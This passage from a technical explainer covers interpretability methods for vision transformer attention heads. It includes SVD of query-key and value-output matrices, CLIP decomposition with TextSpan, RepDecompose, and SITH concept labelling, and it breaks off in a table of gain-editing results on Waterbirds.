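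In LLaVA-type models, the hooks extend to the image encoder. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.clip_vision_encoder module* lists the embeddings, the stack of encoder layers and the LayerNorms before and after the stack. In May 2026 the adapters in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* included three LLaVA variants and the multimodal Gemma 3, but no standalone vision transformer. Support for standalone vision transformers came within months. A code change mirrored on GitCode records that the developers had verified "a few models" of the ViT type and the AST type, which applies a vision transformer to spectrograms. By September, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* listed a total of more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families.

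TransformerLens supports some models without giving access to their attention heads. Its adapter for Florence-2, a Microsoft model that captions images, treats the image encoder as a single block, so hooks can capture what enters and leaves the encoder but nothing inside it. The developers' automatic tests of individual components also skipped the vision encoders of multimodal models, according to their notes. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how users can write an adapter for a model that lacks one and register it without changing the library. The registered name has to match the one in the model's Hugging Face configuration.

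NNsight is the general alternative, giving access to the internal values of any PyTorch model. *Prisma* notes that it is not specific to vision. Because it is general, the user works with the original model's names and packed weights, and has to separate the heads and fold LayerNorm by hand.

Generative vision-language models also have a dedicated library, which Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) presented in *Spectra* at the ACL conference. The library supports Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM.

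Prisma probably takes the least work for an ordinary classifier or a CLIP image encoder. TransformerLens and Spectra are better suited to questions that also involve the language model, and NNsight to unusual architectures.

Some methods come with their own code, which performs one task on a narrower set of models. DissectingViT computes the singular modes of query-key matrices. SITH does the same for value-output matrices in CLIP and describes the resulting directions in words. vit-decompose splits a model's final representation into direct contributions instead of factoring weights. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) applies it to models that the other two don't cover, including Swin and MaxViT.

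### Extracting the modes of one layer

The steps are the same with any of these libraries or without one. In timm's version of ViT-B/16, each transformer layer uses one linear layer, `qkv`, to compute the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads together. The source code of flowvision, another collection of image models, has the same layout. The `qkv` weight matrix has 3 × 768 = 2,304 rows and 768 columns, because PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row for each output.

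The code splits those 2,304 outputs first into queries, keys and values, then into heads, then into the 64 coordinates of each head. Counting from zero, head 3 therefore has its query weights in rows 192 to 255, its key weights in rows 960 to 1,023 and its value weights in rows 1,728 to 1,791. Its output weights are columns 192 to 255 of a second layer, `proj`. The following lines separate all 12 heads, fold LayerNorm into the query and key weights, and decompose the 12 query-key matrices:

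```python
W = block.attn.qkv.weight.reshape(3, 12, 64, 768)
W_Q, W_K, W_V = W.transpose(-1, -2)        # each 12 x 768 x 64
b_Q, b_K, b_V = block.attn.qkv.bias.reshape(3, 12, 64)
W_O = block.attn.proj.weight.T.reshape(12, 64, 768)

gamma, beta = block.norm1.weight, block.norm1.bias

def fold(W, b):
    b = b + beta @ W                       # shift goes into the bias
    W = gamma[:, None] * W                 # scale goes into the weights
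    return W - W.mean(dim=-2, keepdim=True), b

W_Q, b_Q = fold(W_Q, b_Q)
W_K, b_K = fold(W_K, b_K)
U, S, V = FactoredMatrix(W_Q, W_K.transpose(-1, -2)).svd()
```

The LayerNorm to fold is the one just before attention, which is called `norm1` in timm and `ln_1` in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*. Ready-made folding functions may fail when the queries, keys and values are packed together. According to TransformerLens' notes on InternLM2, a language model that also packs them, the standard function looks for separate matrices and would silently skip the attention layer.

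The value-output matrix is built from `W_V`, folded in the same way, and `W_O`. DINOv2 models multiply each attention layer's output by a learned vector (LayerScale) before adding it to the residual stream, so that vector should be folded into `W_O`. CLIP has an additional LayerNorm before its first layer (spelled `pre_layrnorm` in Hugging Face's code), so its residual stream starts with the output of that LayerNorm rather than the plain sum of patch and position embeddings.

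TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* documents `collapse_l`, a method for when only one side of a matrix matters. It drops the left singular vectors and returns a 64 × 768 matrix for each head. For a value-output matrix, this keeps the directions the head can write and their strengths, but not what it reads.

The next step is to run the model on an image, with a hook on the input of `norm1` to record the 197 token vectors $x_i$. Dividing each vector by its standard deviation, computed with LayerNorm's $\epsilon$, gives $z_i$. Subtracting the mean is unnecessary because the folded weights already do it. Each token then has two coordinates on mode $k$: $z_i u_k$ as a query and $z_i v_k$ as a key. Leaving out the CLS token and arranging the other 196 values in a 14 × 14 grid gives two heat maps for every mode, one showing which patches attend through that mode and the other showing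 which patches they attend to. Two negative coordinates have a positive product, so a mode matches dark areas of the query map with dark areas of the key map, just as it matches bright areas with bright areas.

One layer has 12 × 64 = 768 such modes, and the whole model has 9,216. Before looking at any of them, it is worth checking that they add up to the scores that the model computes:

$$8\, s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (z_i u_k)(z_j v_k) \;+\; \tilde{b}_Q \tilde{W}_K^\top z_j^\top \;+\; c_i$$

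As before, $c_i$ stands for the terms that cancel in softmax, so only a comparison of raw scores needs it.

Getting the model's own scores can take an extra step. The torchvision code turns off the option to return attention weights, and Hugging Face models by default use a fast implementation that doesn't expose them. TransformerLens switches many models to a slower implementation for this reason. The two implementations are mathematically equivalent but differ slightly in rounding. Another way to get the scores is to hook the output of `qkv`, split it into heads and multiply the queries by the keys. In single precision, the two sets of scores should agree to about four or five significant digits.

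This check catches mistakes that inspecting the SVD would miss. If the code takes the queries of head 3 and the keys of head 4, the product still has 64 modes. If it swaps queries and keys within a head, the matrix is transposed, but its singular values do not change. Some models also store the blocks in an unexpected order. In CodeGen, a language model with an adapter in TransformerLens, the packed weight has four partitions, each in the order query, value, key.

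Folding errors can also go unnoticed. In 2026 the TransformerLens developers found that folding biases made one language model crash and slightly changed the output of another, Starcoder2. Their test suite had missed both problems because its usual settings skipped the tests that cover processed weights. The corresponding check for value-output matrices is to add the outputs of all 12 heads, including biases, and compare the total with the output of `proj`.

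### Architectures that don't fit the recipe

The SVD works on Swin's query-key matrices. But Swin only lets a patch attend within a small window of the image, so a mode can show a strong match between patches that never attend to each other. The SVD also leaves out the learned number that each head adds to the score based on the two patches' relative position. Between stages, Swin merges neighbouring patches and widens their vectors, so heads in different stages don't share one residual stream. A virtual weight between them has to include the merging layer and its LayerNorm. MaxViT also uses convolutions, which the head formulas leave out.

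Other models normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. In the common version, each head divides its query by the root mean square of the query's entries and multiplies it by a learned vector $g_Q$, and it treats the key in the same way with $g_K$. Leaving biases aside, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} \propto \frac{\hat{x}_i\, W_Q\, \text{diag}(g_Q \odot g_K)\, W_K^\top\, \hat{x}_j^\top}{\text{rms}(q_i)\;\text{rms}(k_j)}$$

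The learned vectors can be folded into the factored matrix, but the query and key divisors change with each token. As with LayerNorm, the key's divisor can reorder a query's scores, so the largest term in a sum over modes may not belong to the patch that receives the most attention. Some language models in TransformerLens, such as MiniMax-M2, normalise the queries of all heads together, so the scale of one head's scores depends on the other heads' weights.

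Rotary position embeddings, which DINOv3 uses, cause the most trouble. They rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's position, and the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the offset $\Delta$ between the patches:

$$M_\Delta = W_Q\, R_\Delta\, W_K^\top$$

A head has a separate query-key matrix for every offset $\Delta$ between two patches. On a 14 × 14 grid, offsets run from −13 to 13 in each direction, which makes 27² = 729 matrices per head. They all have rank at most 64 and read from the same two subspaces, but their singular vectors differ. Decomposing the matrix for $\Delta = 0$ describes only how a patch matches itself, while averaging over offsets can cancel a preference that reverses with direction.

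The software also has to rotate the same pairs of coordinates as the model. Some models pair neighbouring coordinates, and others pair each coordinate in the first half of the head with one in the second half. When TransformerLens used the second convention on ERNIE 4.5, a Baidu language model that follows the first, the output was off by as much as 13.6 logits. The value-output matrix avoids both problems because neither rotation nor query-key normalisation changes the values.

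## What each head adds to the image representation

A head's matrices describe only what the head can do. To find out what it contributed to the representation of a given image, a researcher can run the model on that image and split the output into parts. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) does this for CLIP. Each part can be described in words because CLIP represents images and text in the same space.

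### Splitting CLIP's image vector

CLIP's image encoder passes the final CLS vector through one last LayerNorm and then multiplies it by the projection matrix $P$ that leads into the shared space. With the LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation frozen, the two steps become a single linear map $\tilde{P}$ plus a constant, so the image vector $z$ splits up just as the residual stream does:

$$z = x^0_{\text{CLS}}\tilde{P} + \sum_{\ell,h} a^{\ell,h}_{\text{CLS}}\tilde{P} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}_{\text{CLS}}\tilde{P} + \text{constant}$$

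A component's direct contribution is its own term in this sum. A head's term splits further, into one part for each token it attends to:

$$a^{\ell,h}_{\text{CLS}}\tilde{P} = \sum_j c^{\ell,h}_j, \qquad c^{\ell,h}_j = A^{\ell,h}_{\text{CLS},j}\; \hat{x}_j\, W_V^{\ell,h} W_O^{\ell,h}\, \tilde{P}$$

For ViT-L/14, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, this gives almost 99,000 small vectors per image. Summing them over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one vector per image position.

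Suppose the shared space has two dimensions and the model has three components. Head A adds (0.6, 0), head B adds (0.1, 0.5) and an MLP adds (0, −0.1), so the image vector is (0.7, 0.4). Its dot product with a text vector (1, 0) is 0.7, of which head A supplies 0.6, head B 0.1 and the MLP nothing. Its dot product with (0, 1) is 0.4, with 0.5 from head B and −0.1 from the MLP. CLIP also divides by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change which caption scores highest.

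A head can have a large share without helping to distinguish images. If head A adds (0.6, 0) to every image's representation, it raises the score of the caption at (1, 0) by the same amount for each one, so its contribution carries no information about the image.

### Which layers and components matter directly

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset, to three OpenCLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They averaged out the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once. This changed only the terms the MLPs add to the final sum, and the MLPs still fed later layers as usual. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14.

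Averaging out every attention layer except the last four had little effect on accuracy, but averaging out those four as well reduced it drastically. In ViT-L/14, the 64 heads in those four layers, out of 384 in total, therefore account for most of the direct effect.

How much the MLPs contribute depends on the task. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) kept only the heads' contributions in a large OpenCLIP model and set the rest to zero. Average accuracy over ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%. It fell by 3 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but by 15 on SUN397, a set of scenes. Setting a term to zero also removes its constant part, which mean ablation keeps, so some of these losses may not come from removing information about the image.

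### Describing a head with TextSpan

A head's direct contributions over many images form a cloud of points in the shared space. Principal component analysis would find the directions in which the cloud spreads most, but those directions have no names. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, restricts the search to directions that come from captions:

1. Run the model on many images and stack the head's direct contributions as the rows of a matrix.
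2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project each text vector onto the space that the rows span.
3. Take the dot product of each description with each row, and compute its variance over the images.
4. Keep the description with the highest variance.
5. Remove its direction from all the rows and all the other descriptions, then go back to step 3 until there are enough descriptions.

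For example, suppose a head writes (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images, and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "a red ball" at (0.8, 0.6). The variances are 2, 0.5 and 1.46, so TextSpan picks "red" first. Step 5 then reduces "a red ball" to (0, 0.6), which has a variance of 0.18, so TextSpan picks "round" next, with a variance of 0.5. Variance ignores sign, so the label "red" covers images that the head pushes away from red as well as those it pushes towards it.

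The pool had 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. Some heads in ViT-L/14 got strikingly uniform descriptions, and others didn't (layers count from 0, so layer 23 is the last):

| Layer and head | Three of the top five descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | charcoal gray; sepia-toned photograph; red | colour |
| 22, 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | shape |
| 23, 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | count |
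| 21, 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | place |
| 20, 9 | Asian temple; city nightlife; the letter R | unclear |

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions and replaced every other component's output with its mean. The modified model reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the intact model. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because apart from constants, a head's output spans at most 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions in that space would preserve most of it. Stronger evidence is that sentences generated by ChatGPT outperformed both common English words and random directions at every number of descriptions tried, from 10 to 60.

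Image searches also support some of the labels. The researchers ranked images by how similar a single head's contributions were. For the same picture, a search using a colour head returned other pictures of black-and-white objects, while one using a counting head returned pictures of two objects.

The choice of candidate descriptions probably makes heads look more specialised than they are. After a first round, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head is more likely to get five colour descriptions when the pool contains many colours. Each head's role is also based on only its first five descriptions, although it takes dozens to reproduce the head's output.

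### Segmenting an image by summing over heads

Summing the contributions by position instead of by head shows which parts of the image support a caption. For each patch position, Gandelsman and colleagues summed $c^{\ell,h}_j$ over all layers and heads and took the dot product with the text vector for "An image of a" followed by the class name. They subtracted the average heat map over all ImageNet classes, then applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. They could leave out the heads' contributions from the CLS token because averaging them out lowered accuracy by only about one point.

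On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, even though the model had not been trained to segment. Among the six earlier explanation methods compared, GradCAM scored highest, at 70.3%. Mean intersection over union, a stricter measure that divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, was 54.5%, compared with at most 47.5% for the earlier methods.

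The same sum can be restricted to one head. Head 13 in layer 22 has a direction labelled "Photo taken in Paris, France", and in one photograph the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to that direction.

By layer 22, the vector at each position has already taken in information from other patches, so $c^{\ell,h}_j$ shows where the head read information, which isn't always where that information originated in the image. The good segmentation scores suggest that much of it stays near its original position.

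### Models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text space, and many have extra operations that make the formula above invalid. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi dealt with both problems in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, the paper behind vit-decompose.

The first algorithm, RepDecompose, removes the need for a separate derivation for each architecture. While a model runs, the software builds a graph of the operations that lead to the output. RepDecompose follows this graph backwards from the final representation. It applies each linear operation to every term separately, and where the model combines heads or tokens, it splits the result into one term per head or token. It stops at nonlinear operations such as GELU. It also cuts the graph at the input of each component, so that it returns only direct contributions. The same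 code handles Swin's merging of neighbouring patches and models that average their final tokens instead of using a CLS token.

The second algorithm, CompAlign, translates the contributions into CLIP's space. It learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the mapped contributions $c_i$ add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\| f_i^\top f_i - I \big\|_F$$

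The first term rewards agreement with CLIP and needs images but no class labels. The second keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection. Without the second term, a map could stretch a direction that the component barely uses and make a minor role look like the main one. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps never change which of two vectors is longer, whether the vectors come from the same component or different ones, each map must be a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant that all the maps share.

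DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, provides a way to check the translation to CLIP, because TextSpan can describe its components with the model's own class vectors. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared those descriptions with the ones they got after mapping to CLIP. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten classes matched exactly, compared with 8% when they used one map for all components. CompAlign is therefore better than a single map, but the exact wording of a translated label is unreliable.

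Ablation also showed that not all vision transformers depend on their last few layers as heavily as CLIP does. When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its average, starting from the last layer and working backwards, the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet images (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT) declined slowly and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. Ablating the last four layers hardly affected MaxViT. The split followed the training data rather than the use of labels, since DINO and DINOv2 both learn without labels but only DINOv2's accuracy fell quickly.

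### How specialised the heads are

In models other than CLIP, Balasubramanian and colleagues found no one-to-one match between components and features. Many components encoded the same feature, especially in the ImageNet-trained models. Single components in Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any particular feature, but groups of them encoded features well.

They therefore replaced labels with scores. To score a component for "pattern", they encoded examples such as "striped" and "spotted" as text, then projected both the component's contribution and the full representation onto the space spanned by these encodings. The score is the correlation between the two projections over many images. They also ranked components by how closely each tracked CLIP's own image-text similarities, and the two rankings agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for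 MaxViT.

Even in CLIP, only a minority of heads have clear roles. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had ChatGPT name the concept shared by the top five TextSpan descriptions of each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted that concept. The share of heads whose five descriptions all fitted ranged from 16.7% in a ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in a ViT-L/14. These figures may overstate how many heads have clear roles, because some of the concepts are vague. Among the ten fully consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, two are labelled "Visual" and one "Creative". Larger models tended to have more consistent heads, in line with *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), which gave two large models entanglement scores of about 0.35 and four base models scores between 0.44 and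 0.54.

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether consistent heads matter more, by setting heads' attention weights to zero in the running model. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the ten consistent heads and to 65.4% without the four least consistent ones. A fairer comparison, with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, still showed a larger loss for the consistent heads. One exception is a ViT-B/16 trained on the LAION dataset, where removing the smaller group of least consistent heads hurt CIFAR-10 accuracy more than removing the consistent ones.

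The best evidence that the labels given to heads are meaningful comes from removing heads by concept. Removing the location heads from a ViT-B/16 cut its accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1% at recognising the country where a photo was taken, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Object heads gave much weaker evidence. Removing them from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads.

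A few heads can be enough for a task. Basile and colleagues kept 5% of the heads in their large OpenCLIP model, about 19 of 384, and set everything else to zero. When they chose the heads by their accuracy on labelled examples, the reduced model averaged 73% over ten datasets, slightly above the full model's 70%. Random sets of the same size scored 33%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the selected heads reached 85% and the full model 54%, so the other components were obscuring information that the model already had.

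Basile and colleagues also examined whether a head's role lies along one direction or several. They described each late head twice, once with TextSpan and once using only the first principal component of its output. The two sets of descriptions nearly matched for some heads, including one in layer 22 that recognizes letters, but differed for others, which means those heads' roles were spread over several directions. The roles carried over between datasets. For instance, a head that picked out numbers stood out on both MNIST and a dataset of photographed house numbers.

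Work from 2026 puts the roles to use. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, group TextSpan phrases into concepts and compute the entropy of each head's phrases over those groups,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of phrases in group $j$. A head whose phrases all fall in one group has entropy 0, and one that splits evenly between two groups has entropy 1. Low-entropy heads count as specialists in an attribute such as colour, and high-entropy heads as generalists. When adapting CLIP to new tasks, Ma and colleagues let newly trained tokens interact with the matching specialists but kept them away from the generalists. The harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and new classes was 82.7%, compared with 80.9% when all late heads were open to the new tokens and 80.7% when none were. Neither comparison shuffled the roles among the heads, so the gain might come from shielding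 some heads rather than the right ones. Scattered phrases could also simply mean that TextSpan failed to describe a head.

Specialised heads exist in generative models too. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) found colour heads in the language half of LLaVA-NeXT, using a method closely related to TextSpan that replaces captions with the language model's vocabulary. Reversing the sign of 16 heads' outputs removed almost all colour words from the model's image captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. It is less clear whether specialisation makes a model better. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation across architectures but does not claim that it holds for every task.

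### What a direct contribution leaves out

A component with a small direct contribution can still be essential, because later components may depend on it. Suppose the toy model's residual stream has a third coordinate, which the projection into the shared space ignores. An early head C writes (0, 0, 1), and head A writes its 0.6 along the first axis only when the third coordinate is 1. Head C's direct contribution is zero, but removing it from the running model also stops head A from writing, so the score for the caption at (1, 0) falls from 0.7 to 0.1.

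The ablation results for MLPs and early layers measure only these components' direct contributions to the output. The late heads of ViT-L/14 can pick out shapes and places because 20 earlier layers have processed their input, and the neurons in its MLPs can affect the output through later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues name these indirect effects as a limitation of their study. RepDecompose could in principle return terms for one component acting through another, but Balasubramanian and colleagues left those for later work. Switching heads off in the running model, as Madasu and colleagues did, captures both direct and indirect effects but can't separate them.

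A single label may also hide several functions. TextSpan finds the directions of greatest variance over a particular set of images, so it may miss a function that matters for only a few of them. In a language model, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly tied to each head of GPT-2 Small and judged that only 14 of the 144 heads plausibly did a single job, though vision models may differ. For heads without a clear role, Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations: the head may have no coherent property, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may make sense only together with others. As late as November 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) still described the behaviour of individual heads as underexplored.

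## Value-output matrices: what a head can read and write

A direct contribution belongs to a single image, so describing a head that way takes many images, and the description depends on which ones. The value-output matrix $W_V W_O$ is the same for every image, and its singular modes show what the head is able to move from one token to another. With $u_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ now standing for the modes of this matrix, the head's output for token $i$ is

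$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,\hat{x}_j u_k\Big)\,\sigma_k\, v_k^\top$$

The part in brackets is the attention-weighted average of how far the tokens point along $u_k$, the mode's read direction. The mode multiplies this average by the gain $\sigma_k$ and adds that much of $v_k$, its write direction, to the residual stream.

Apart from a constant bias, a head's output always lies in the space spanned by its 64 write directions. What it writes within that space depends on the image. Suppose one mode has a gain of 5 and another has a gain of 1, and the tokens the head attends to in a photograph average 0.02 along the first mode's read direction and 0.9 along the second's. The head then writes 0.1 along the first mode's write direction and 0.9 along the second's, so the first mode contributes a ninth as much despite having five times the gain.

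*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads in language models as gated channels. A head passes information between two tokens only if they match along a strong mode of the query-key matrix and the source token also points along a strong read direction of the value-output matrix.

### SITH: putting write directions into words

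Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, label the modes of CLIP's heads with a method they call SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). They mainly studied the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which have 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 modes, and concentrated on the write directions because these feed straight into the final image vector. For each head, SITH takes five steps:

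1. Fold the LayerNorm scale and mean subtraction into $W_V$, and subtract the mean from each row of $W_O$. The head then never writes along the all-ones vector, which every later LayerNorm would remove anyway.
2. Compute the SVD of $W_V W_O$.
3. Pass each write direction through CLIP's final LayerNorm and projection $P$, as if it were the final CLS vector of an image, and rescale the result to length one.
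4. Subtract the average image vector and rescale again. Treat the text vector of every candidate concept in the same way, using the average text vector.
5. Approximate the result with a short weighted list of concepts.

In symbols, with "norm" for rescaling to length one, steps 3 and 4 turn a write direction into

$$\hat{v}_k = \text{norm}\Big(\text{norm}\big(\text{LN}(v_k^\top)\,P\big) - \mu_{\text{img}}\Big)$$

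Step 4 deals with the "modality gap", the separation between images and texts in CLIP's shared space, which makes it harder to match a write direction with its concept. The average $\mu_{\text{img}}$ comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned images. SITH doesn't record head outputs on a dataset, and Gentile and colleagues call it data-free, but its labels depend on this one average.

### How COMP chooses the concepts

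The simplest way to label $\hat{v}_k$ is to list the concepts with the highest cosine similarity to it, a method known as top-k. The list tends to repeat one idea, so for a direction that represents a red apple, it might contain only words for red.

Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm, picks concepts one at a time. After each pick, it fits all the chosen concepts to the target, using weights that can't be negative. It then subtracts this fit from the target and picks the concept that best matches the residual. This gives a closer approximation, but the concepts may have little to do with each other.

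SITH uses a variant called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which also rewards similarity to the concepts already chosen. If $r$ is the residual and $S$ is the set of chosen concepts, a candidate $\hat\gamma$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(\hat\gamma) = r \cdot \hat\gamma \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \hat\gamma \cdot \hat{s}$$

The sum is zero for the first pick, when $S$ is empty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain matching pursuit. Gentile and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.3$ and used up to five concepts for their published labels.

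Suppose all three methods have picked "red", whose similarity to the target is 0.6, and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Similarity to target | Match with residual | Similarity to "red" | COMP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.305 |
| poppy | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| telephone | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.330 |

Top-k picks "crimson" next, which adds almost nothing. Plain matching pursuit picks "telephone", and COMP picks "poppy".

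The concepts come from ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual knowledge graph with 1.35 million words and phrases. Some of the resulting labels are easy to read (the numbers are the concepts' weights):

| Layer and head | First three concepts for one write direction |
|---|---|
| 23, 8 | pink red (0.31); red telephone (0.16); red and white factors (0.15) |
| 22, 7 | late december (0.19); winterwear (0.18); barren trees in winter (0.17) |
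| 21, 11 | ocean beach (0.13); surf culture (0.12); sandiego (0.11) |
| 20, 4 | two girls (0.21); doublepack (0.21); two combatants (0.19) |

Other directions are odd. One that Gentile and colleagues summarise as "dress" includes the concept "drawer under telephone", and the top concept for one they summarise as "paper" is "uncensorship".

The leading modes of a head often share a theme, which often matches TextSpan's label for that head, as with head 11 in layer 21, which TextSpan labels a place head. This agreement is good evidence for the themes because TextSpan uses the head's outputs on images and SITH uses its weights, although both rely on CLIP's text encoder. Gentile and colleagues also found colour heads in a smaller and a larger OpenCLIP model, and heads for places, materials and numbers in MobileCLIP, which has a different architecture.

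Labelling the read directions as well gives each mode a pair of labels. The colour head in layer 23 has modes that go from orange to purple and from yellow to blue, and a materials head has one from metal to leather. Taken literally, the colour head writes "blue" where it reads "yellow", but Gentile and colleagues did not test whether heads do this on images. The read labels are also less reliable, because $P$ is trained on the output of the last layer, while a head reads from the residual stream earlier in the network.

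### The sign of a write direction

An SVD can return either $(u_k, v_k)$ or $(-u_k, -v_k)$, and COMP may label $v_k$ and $-v_k$ differently because its weights can't be negative. Ignoring the centring, suppose a write direction is (1, 0), "red" lies at (1, 0) and "green" lies at (−0.8, 0.6). COMP labels the direction "red". If the SVD had returned (−1, 0), the label would have been "green", with a weight of 0.8. Each label describes half of the mode, which writes towards red when its reading is positive and towards green when it is negative.

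In their supplement, Gentile and colleagues mention this ambiguity only when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, where they take absolute values. They give no rule for choosing a sign before running COMP, so a label presumably describes whichever sign the SVD routine returned. The centring subtracts the same image average from both versions, so the two targets are no longer exact opposites, but this doesn't determine which sign is correct.

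With only one label per write direction, half of what a mode writes may go undescribed. Someone searching the labels for background modes to edit could then miss one with "forest" on its unlabelled side, even though switching off that mode would remove both halves. Running COMP on both $v_k$ and $-v_k$ would avoid this problem.

### Do the labels fit the directions?

Gentile and colleagues scored the labels on fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a write direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. For interpretability, the language model GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the concepts pointed to a single theme. Top-k produced coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved even with 50 concepts. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well but produced lists with mixed themes. COMP kept most of matching pursuit's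 fidelity and much of top-k's coherence.

The coherence ratings are weak evidence about CLIP, because COMP selects phrases for the same coherence that the judge scores. If a direction mixes two unrelated features, COMP may return a coherent list that covers only one of them. Gentile and colleagues don't report COMP's score on random directions, which would be a useful comparison because a list of 1.35 million phrases may well contain five related ones near almost any vector.

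A fixed list also limits what the labels can describe. ConceptNet gave higher fidelity with every algorithm than three smaller lists: WordNet (153,000 entries), a list of 15,000 common words and phrases from image captions, and TextSpan's 3,498 sentences. The list of 15,000 leaves out near-duplicates, so its labels can't distinguish cherry red from scarlet red, and both it and TextSpan's list exclude unsafe terms that CLIP represents. But a longer list would come closer to any vector, even a meaningless one, so the higher fidelity doesn't prove that the labels are better. No list fully reconstructed every direction. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is partly noise with no human meaning, though it could also be visual information that has no common name.

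Fidelity was lower in earlier layers. The paper suggests that heads in these layers may write simpler visual features than the mostly high-level concepts in ConceptNet. It also suggests that the projection $P$ may fit the residual stream less well there, because later layers still change the stream.

Gentile and colleagues also replaced all the write directions in the last layer with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and three sets of finer categories (cars, flowers and pets). To return from the shared space to the residual stream, they added the image average and applied an approximate inverse of $P$. Accuracy hardly changed, so either these tasks didn't depend on what the reconstructions lost in that layer, or other layers made up for it. The modified model kept its original read directions and gains, and its other 23 layers were unchanged.

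They also checked the labels against images. For each write direction, they searched CC12M for the images whose CLS vectors at that layer were closest to it in direction, and a vision-language model rated how well the label matched four of these images, from 0 to 2. Scores were high in all four layers, highest in the last, and above TextSpan's even when TextSpan used ConceptNet. But the scoring was lenient. They prompted the model to "be imaginative" and accept symbolic and abstract connections, and two fitting images out of four were enough for full marks. A CLS vector can also point along a head's write direction because of other components, so the test supports the direction's label but doesn't show that the head writes along that direction for those images.

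### Editing the gains

If a mode's label is right, changing the mode's gain should affect what the label names. Experiments that change the gain give better evidence than the ratings because the language model's only role is to choose the modes, and the outcome is measured as ordinary accuracy.

Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background may belong to the wrong habitat. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and CLIP often goes by the background instead. GPT-5-mini read the five concepts for each of the 4,096 modes and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly they described an outdoor place. Gentile and colleagues set the gain to zero for every mode that scored 3 or more. Worst-group accuracy in the table is accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background:

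| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random modes removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
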